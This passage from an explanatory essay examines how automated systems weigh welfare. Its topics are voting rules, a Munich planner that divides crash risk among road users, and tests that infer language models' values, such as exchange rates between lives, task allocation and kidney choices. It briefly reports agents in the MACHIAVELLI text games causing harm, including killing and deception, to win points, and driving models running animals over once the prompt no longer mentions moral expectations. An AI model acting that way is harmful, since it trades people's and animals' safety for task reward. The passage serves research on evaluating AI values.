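| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest majority from the cycle and elects B. The voters' rankings are the same each time, so the choice of rule decides the winner. Social choice theorists can work out which conditions each rule meets, but somebody still has to decide which conditions matter.

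Seth Baum therefore seems right, as do Baum and Slavkovik, that polling can't replace moral judgment. There is still reason to ask people, because a designer who picks weights from theory also has to decide who counts and how to measure their welfare, and is less likely to notice what other people would object to. Conitzer and colleagues' proposal at least lets outsiders see and criticise the rule, but a poll alone gives them no grounds for rejecting its result. If most respondents would give a kidney to the patient who drinks less, the poll still can't establish whether drinking should count at all.

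## A worked system that divides risk among road users

A driverless car's position on the road constantly affects how much danger other people are in, even though the car rarely has to choose whom to hit. Suppose it is driving between a truck and a cyclist. If it moves towards the cyclist, a collision between them becomes more likely, and the cyclist would be harmed far more than the car. Moving towards the truck puts more of the risk on the car's own passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, worry that manufacturers will favour their passengers, since many people want to ride in a car that protects them whatever happens to others. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, designed a planner that counts everyone's risk.

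### From a prediction to a risk

The planner assigns each road user a risk, R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then turns the risks into a cost for each path the car could take. A cost is a score with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the lowest one.

Sensor noise, hidden areas and other people's movements all make collisions uncertain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a working version that models only the uncertainty from movements. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread around it, and the planner uses this prediction to calculate the chance of overlap with the car's own path.

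To estimate harm, the planner first works out how abruptly a collision between A and B would change A's speed:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A second formula converts the change into harm:

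H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, and c_area depends on where the impact falls. H is based on the probability of an injury of level 3 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The formula therefore counts a level 3 injury the same as a death, although the US transport values given earlier put a level 3 injury at about a tenth of a death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they didn't want to rank death against lifelong disability.

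If the chance of a collision is 2% and the harm would be 0.3, the risk is 0.006. Risk varies along a path, so the planner records each road user's highest risk.

### Three terms and four cases

The 2021 cost combines three terms:

J = (w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M) × γᵗ

J_B is the total of everyone's risk, J_E adds up the differences in risk between every pair of road users, and J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The weights w set the importance of each term. The last factor, with γ at most 1, reduces how much a risk counts when it lies t time steps ahead. The discount makes sense because a car can usually brake or steer to avoid a danger five seconds ahead, but not one that is half a second ahead.

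Geisslinger and colleagues test the terms on four cases. The table works them out, with ten people in the second case:

| Case | Option | Total risk | Differences | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people certainly die | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | One has a 1% chance of harm 0.01, the other is safe | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | One person has a 1% chance of harm 1, nine are safe | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |
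| 2 | All ten certainly suffer harm 0.99 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Trolley: one person dies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Trolley: five people die | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | One person dies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Five people suffer harm 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first case, minimising the difference term alone would mean choosing two certain deaths over a negligible risk, an extreme example of levelling down. In the second, minimising the greatest-harm term alone would mean seriously harming all ten people, and the choice would be the same if there were a million of them. Adding the three terms with equal weights avoids both results. The two deaths cost 3 and the negligible risk 0.01, while harming all ten people costs 10.89 and the alternative 1.10. In the trolley case, the options differ only in their total. In the fourth case, the totals are equal and the other two terms are lower for the five injuries.

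The 5 to 5 tie in the trolley case depends on leaving out the car. The paper's definition counts the car as a road user, and the car's risk here is 0. With the car included, one death gives six differences of 1 and five deaths give ten, so the difference term also favours the single death. The planner still makes the same choice, but the paper is wrong that this choice depends on the total alone.

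The same correction matters more in the first case. If the car counts as a third party at no risk, the two deaths score 2 on differences and the tiny risk scores 0.0002, so the term no longer ranks the deaths as better. A pedestrian safe on the pavement would have the same effect. The term therefore fails separability, and in traffic its result can depend on how many uninvolved people the sensors detect.

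### Adding a risk limit and responsibility

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the working version in February 2023. The planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* can't be in the top level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any. For fully valid paths, the cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. For the rest, it covers only risk.
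4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then plans again.

If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit and staying behind wouldn't, the car stays behind, however long the delay. But if every path exceeds the limit, the planner takes the one with the lowest risk cost, so no road user is guaranteed that their risk will stay within the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a figure for the limit, which they think society should agree on.

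This version replaces the total risk with the average and the sum of differences with the average difference, so that the terms stay on the same scale in light and heavy traffic. But averaging also makes the same danger to a cyclist count for less against a faster journey on a busy street. A cyclist's risk of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the average when there are two road users but only 0.0005 when there are twenty, while the terms for the car's comfort and progress don't shrink in the same way.

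A fourth term reduces the weight on risks to people who are responsible for them. If someone's responsibility is 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the average. People can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, drove a heavy vehicle or had room to avoid the crash, as drivers who hit the car in front usually did. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know the car will stop. The paper acknowledges that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

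The formula in the 2022 preprint also needs a correction. It divides the risk term by the number of road users but doesn't divide the reduction for responsibility. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.5, the responsible person's risk would have a weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so a plan would score better the more it endangered them. According to the paper, the reduction should never have that effect, so it should also be divided by the number of road users.

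### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally. It didn't use the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't respond to the car.

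The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The paper attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the first is worrying because a planner that lowers its estimate of risk without reducing harm is optimising a flawed proxy.

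Equal weights can also make the planner choose a path that is more dangerous for everyone, a problem not discussed in the paper. Suppose a car and a cyclist are the only road users, and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. On the first path, the cyclist's risk is 0.01 and the car's is 0, so the average risk (0.005) plus the difference (0.01) gives a cost of 0.015. On the second, each has a risk of 0.014, so the cost is 0.014 + 0 = 0.014, and the planner chooses this path. A path that is riskier for everyone can't have the lower cost if the weight on differences is less than half the weight on average risk. The two terms together are then a generalised Gini function of people's risks.

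Equal weights also do not give the terms equal influence. A 2% chance of a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01, but it enters the greatest-harm term as 0.5. The 2023 version raises that term to a power to compensate, and a power of 10 would cut 0.5 to about 0.001. The choice of power can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights. The term also needs a cutoff, because a bell curve never reaches zero, so every path carries some chance of hitting every road user.

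In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) instead took the weights from a survey of people's preferences. This replaces an arbitrary choice with a documented one, but as with other learned weights, a popular set could still have the fault just described.

### Do the principles conflict?

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected in a 2023 comment that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The Munich team doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, although Geisslinger's thesis, submitted two months after the comment appeared, includes a section on the choice of principles.

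The 2021 paper contains part of an answer. Its cases show that the principles can conflict and that each one alone leads to a terrible choice in some situation, so it argues for combining them. That is a fair defence of using several terms, but it doesn't justify any particular weights, and the weights determine the choice whenever the terms conflict. The complaint about context also applies in part to maximin, since Rawls didn't intend it for decisions as small as a single manoeuvre.

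### Risk from each road user's viewpoint

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's viewpoint. If a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, its planner rates the move as safe because its sensors track the other vehicle well. But the other driver hasn't seen the car coming and can't predict what it will do.

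The planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses the other road user's estimated uncertainty about the car. An *egoistic* planner minimises the first, an *altruistic* one minimises the second, and a *collective* one minimises their average. All three also try to keep to a route and a target speed.

The claim that the Munich planner does not account for differences between viewpoints is right about uncertainty but overstated about harm, because the planner's formula already gives the lighter party in a collision a larger change of speed.

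The test used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US highway. The researchers repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk because it put the car in so much danger.

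Taking other viewpoints into account didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and otherwise slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

These percentages measure modelled risk, not crashes. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are at an early stage. The simulated vehicles also didn't react to the car, so the test couldn't include a large part of why surprising people is dangerous, which is that a surprised driver might brake suddenly or swerve.

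### Learning to drive with the same cost

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) put the Munich harm formula and three-term cost into a reinforcement learning agent. The agent earns rewards for speed, progress and reaching its destination, and is trained to keep its accumulated ethical cost below a limit. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replays them more often. Without the extra replay, the agent didn't learn to stay within the limit.

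They trained on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios from the driverless car company Waymo and tested on 75 others. These are the average risks under the strictest limit, alongside an agent trained only on the driving rewards:

| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rewards only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one scenario, the ethical agent stayed behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the agents it was compared with tried to squeeze past.

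Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, which may be true, but their comparison doesn't establish it. The selfish agent only has to keep its cost under the limit, so it gains little by reducing its own risk further. The same numerical limit may also be stricter for the ethical agent, whose cost includes more terms. Under the loosest limit, the selfish agent had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031. Under the strictest limit, the two agents' risk to others differed by only 0.028, while the standard deviation of each agent's results was about 0.07.

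### The German rules

In 2017, a German government commission issued 20 ethical rules for automated driving. As Geisslinger and colleagues report them, the rules forbid using age to decide whom to protect and sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. They allow reducing the expected number of victims if it is a matter of probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be.

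The planner follows the rule on age because it uses no personal characteristics. The Munich team also rejected quality-adjusted life years as a measure of harm because that measure favours the young. But the same impact tends to injure older pedestrians more seriously, so a formula that ignores age probably understates their risk. A planner that gave frail pedestrians more room would need personal information that the rule bars it from using.

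The rule on sacrifice is harder to satisfy. In ordinary traffic the planner shifts small probabilities of harm between people, most of whom will never be in a crash, and the commission's exception seems to cover this. In the trolley case, the same formula leads the planner to kill one identified person to save five. Geisslinger and colleagues present that result as matching human intuition, although they had earlier cited the commission's ban on such sacrifices. The formula works the same way whether the probability of harm is 1% or 100%, so it sets no limit beyond which the planner stops trading one person's safety for another's. The maximum acceptable risk doesn't set one either, because the planner goes back to comparing risk costs when every path exceeds it.

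Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, proposes braking rather than swerving as the default when a crash is imminent. A car that only brakes doesn't redirect danger towards anyone new, and engineers can test the rule more easily than a weighted cost. Braking would sometimes cause more harm than swerving, for example when a small swerve into an empty lane would avoid the crash, so the default needs exceptions. The rule also doesn't specify how the car should divide risk before an emergency, when it sets its speed and its distance from a cyclist.

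### Use on public roads

No published result shows any of these planners controlling a car on a public road. TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) said the Munich software had run only in simulation and that the university planned to test it on the road with EDGAR, its research vehicle. The tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues and by Li and Okhrin were also simulated. Commercial driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their operators haven't published their planners' full cost functions, so outsiders can't check how those cars divide risk between passengers and everyone else.

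## Testing what welfare a system promotes

A system's welfare function may be private or, as in a language model, not written down. A reviewer can still infer the function's weights from the system's choices, much as designers infer people's weights from the choices people make.

### Utilities fitted to paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models. Each question described two outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak, and asked which the model would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

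P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If both variances are 1, an outcome that leads by 1 in average utility has a 76% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2.3 has a 95% chance.

The formula fitted larger models better, and fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences among three outcomes were circular. The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

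To estimate how many lives in one group were worth one life in another, the researchers varied how many people each option saved. For each group, they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people. Suppose the curve is ln N + 2.3 for one country and ln N for another. Saving one person in the first country then has about the same utility as saving ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly ten Christians' lives.

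Ratios like these violate anonymity. The logarithm also differs greatly from the utilitarian sum. On that curve, saving ten people for certain is as good as a coin toss between saving one and saving 100, although the toss saves 50.5 on average. A single ratio can also mislead if the two groups' curves have different slopes. If group A's curve is ln N + 2 and group B's is 1.5 ln N, one A life is worth about 3.8 B lives, but 100 A lives are worth only about 82 B lives.

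### How wording and order affect the ratios

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that answers "A" each time scores 50% for each outcome. Their utilities fitted better with this averaging, which supports the interpretation. A reviewer who asked each question in only one order would mistake this indifference for a strong preference.

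They also tested prompts in seven languages, with typing errors, new labels for the options and different phrasings. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions, but strong correlations don't guarantee stable ratios. If a new wording halved the gaps between countries without changing the effect of numbers, the countries would stay in the same order, but a ratio of 10 would fall to about 3.2.

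Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about pairs of the same 11 countries and let it answer that it had no preference, which it did for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. In a separate test, they gave five models opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. Either change often moved the responses by more than one standard deviation of the differences between real countries.

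The forced choices may still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. Training may have taught GPT-4o to avoid ranking nationalities when a neutral answer is available, and a system that allocates ambulances can't always avoid choosing. But a forced ranking can't distinguish a strong preference from a consistent way of breaking ties. Varying the number of people each option saves can, because a model that only breaks ties in Japan's favour should switch as soon as the other option saves more people. The size of the ratio therefore matters, but Khan and colleagues didn't estimate it.

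Other evidence suggests that the size of the tilt is unstable. The original question could mean "who should be saved?" or "which piece of news would you rather hear?" One critic reran the published code with options that stated both who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The original paper's first author replied that the team had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies, and added that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1. The evidence that GPT-4o's forced answers tilt consistently is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular rate.

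### Newer models

In a later rerun on newer models, only Grok 4 Fast weighted people roughly equally across race and sex. The rerun used a similar method, so the doubts about wording apply to it too.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) covers models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Its questions concern influence and trust rather than lives, such as which of two countries a model would prefer to gain influence. Somebody could prefer Norway to Russia on that question and still value Norwegian and Russian lives equally, so the dashboard neither confirms nor refutes the earlier ratios. Results are given as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point lead means that the model picks the higher-rated entry in 10 of 11 comparisons, not that it values that entry ten times as much. The dashboard also excludes refusals, so if a model refuses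 nine of every ten comparisons, its ratings are based only on the remaining tenth.

Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what welfare a system promotes than opinions are. In a 2026 benchmark, nine models made 7,201 driving decisions in which avoiding an obstacle meant giving something up. All of them reliably steered around rocks, so they understood the trade-off. GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4% of the animals in its way, and GPT-4o mini hit 98.8%. But when the prompt no longer mentioned an expectation of moral behaviour, models almost always ran the animals over. A low hit rate with the standard prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than any settled concern for animals.

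### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put 20 language models in charge of a small town's work. In each of 63 runs, the model handed out 50 maths or research questions to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different abilities. A recipient earned a commission for each task, even if it failed, and the allocating model could then give the failed task to another recipient.

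The benchmark measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it gets. *Fairness* is one minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, *return* is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost, and the score is fairness times return. An allocator that divides all the work equally among k of the 12 recipients has a fairness of k/12. GPT-5's fairness of 0.415 is about what it would get by dividing the work equally among five recipients.

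| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Fairness rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
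| Efficiency rule: one of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and both simple rules beat all of them. (The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over the runs.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because they accept severe inequality in exchange for productivity. The figures don't support this well. An allocator designed only to maximize productivity would aim for the efficiency rule's return of 122, but no model got above 69. GPT-5 scored less than half as high as the fairness rule on equality, and its return was only 14% higher. Grok 4 did worse than the fairness rule on both measures, so a trade-off between them can't explain its result.

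Poor judgment explains more of the pattern. The opening prompt lists each recipient's test scores but not its costs, which the model has to learn from feedback. Many models kept relying on the test scores. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave a recipient had a correlation of 0.88 with that recipient's starting profile but only 0.26 with its actual return. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76.

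"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word under the benchmark's own definition of welfare. If welfare is the number of tasks received, 50 tasks add up to 50 whoever gets them, so a utilitarian would be indifferent to who does. When a recipient fails a task and another recipient retries it, the task counts twice, so choosing recipients who fail maximises total welfare.

In another experiment, the researchers limited how much nine models could write before choosing. They report that the models became more utilitarian as the limit tightened. Under the strictest limit, inequality rose for eight of the nine, but return fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS's return dropped from 69 to 47 while its allocations became much less equal, which looks more like the result of mistakes than a preference for efficiency.

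Prompts could also push the models towards equality. Threatening a penalty for inequality or offering a reward for equality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered return by 6 or 7 points. DeepSeek-V3 had the best result, 34.73 with the offer of a reward, which was still below the fairness rule. Even the standard prompt includes an instruction to be fair and efficient, so the test measures how the models carry it out and doesn't isolate the values they would act on without it. All 20 models date from 2025, so the ranking shouldn't be used to choose among current ones.

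### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares nine language models with people who answered the same questions. Each question describes two patients who need the same kidney. In the first test, 14 pairs of patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer.

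The second test covered every pairing of eight patients, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age first but made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a young, frequent drinker in remission. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker, regardless of age.

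If a model always picks the younger patient, its answers don't reveal an exchange rate between age and the other two features. Any age weight large enough to outweigh those features fits the answers, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weight is infinite. Asking the same questions again won't help. The reviewer has to test smaller age differences, for example by comparing patients aged 30 and 32, to find out whether the other features ever change the model's choice.

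The models differed most from people in cases that earlier research had found divisive. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

The models also showed little of people's hesitation. In the first test, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third answer, people used it in nearly every case and the models hardly ever did. Changing the third answer to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the models.

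This looks odd because GPT-4o refuses to rank countries. Perhaps training discourages models from ranking nationalities, while a patient's age or drinking looks like a legitimate reason to choose. A reviewer who finds a model neutral on one subject therefore can't assume it will be neutral on another.

It is less clear that a model *should* reproduce people's disagreement. If 83% of people would give the kidney to one patient, a system that gives it to the other patient 17% of the time is running a weighted lottery that few of them asked for. Dickerson and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single confident answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes the decision harder to challenge. A system could address that concern by reporting how divided people are, without making its decisions at random.

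The order of priorities also depended on whether the conversation included the model's earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when it did, and reversed the two when it didn't. A hospital that tested a model in one setup and used it in the other could therefore get the opposite policy.

Fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people helped them predict new decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. In a version with the coin toss, the fine-tuned models began to use it, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

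### Scoring a record of decisions

All these tests use invented cases. *Decisional value scores* instead rate the decisions a system has actually made. A reviewer sets a standard, such as "harms nobody", checks each decision against it and reports a total, an average or a proportion. Which of these the reviewer reports can determine which system looks better:

| | Decisions | Harmful decisions | Harm in each | Proportion harmful | Total harm | Average harm |
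|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 1% | 50 | 0.05 |
| System B | 100 | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4 | 0.04 |

The reviewer also needs a baseline for harm, because the same decision can count as a harm under one baseline and a benefit under another. If the mobile clinic goes to Centre, Chloe's welfare is 30. That is a harm of 10 compared with South, her best site, but a benefit of about 3 compared with what she could expect from a site picked at random.

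MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, compares the harm an agent causes with the harm a random player causes. The agent plays 134 text adventure games, choosing the main character's actions. GPT-4 had labelled the scenes for killing, deception, damage to other characters' wellbeing and similar harms. The agent's harm score is its total as a percentage of the random player's, so if the agent causes 40 harms and the random player causes 50, the agent scores 80. The team found a tension between winning points and avoiding harm, and reduced the harm with moral instructions and with penalties for actions that looked harmful.

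The random baseline accounts for some stories containing more violence than others, but a score of 80 is still poor if random play kills many people. Labelling scene by scene can also miss harm that emerges long after the choice that caused it. The agents in the study are now far out of date, but scoring a whole sequence of actions is still useful.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can begin by *changing the units*. Suppose the clinic's software subtracts running costs, in thousands of pounds, from total welfare, and the costs are 30 for North and 5 for Centre. Centre wins by 135 to 130. If somebody enters the same costs in tens of thousands, North wins by 157 to 139.5. A reversal like this shows that the software is using an exchange rate between money and welfare that nobody chose.

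*Adding a useless option*, such as West in the clinic case, shows whether the person who writes the list of options can influence the result. For a language model, the reviewer should also reorder the options, reword the question and allow a neutral answer.

*Varying p* shows whether a decision depends on a precise value that nobody has justified. A language model has no such setting, but the reviewer can infer a range for p from its choices. With the clinic's numbers, choosing North over Centre implies a p above about 0.47, and choosing South over Centre implies a p below about −2.54. A model that makes both choices doesn't follow any p-mean, so neither choice alone justifies calling it utilitarian or egalitarian. *Varying the horizon* reveals benefits and harms that the system leaves out, such as the years a young liver patient gains after the first five.

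*Comparing the system with simple rules* shows whether its complexity improves its results. Useful comparisons include random choice, equal shares and, for each aim, a rule that pursues only that aim. If a simple rule does better on every aim, as the fairness rule did against Grok 4, the system is making mistakes, and its results are poor evidence of how it weighs those aims.

None of these checks can show that the system's inputs measure welfare. To test that, the reviewer has to track real outcomes by group and compare people who received the same score, as researchers did with the health-cost algorithm. Rare harms are easy to miss in small groups. If a system seriously harms 2% of a group, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 people will include none of those harmed, and the reviewer needs about 150 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample should include people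 the system turned down, because they may be the ones it harmed.
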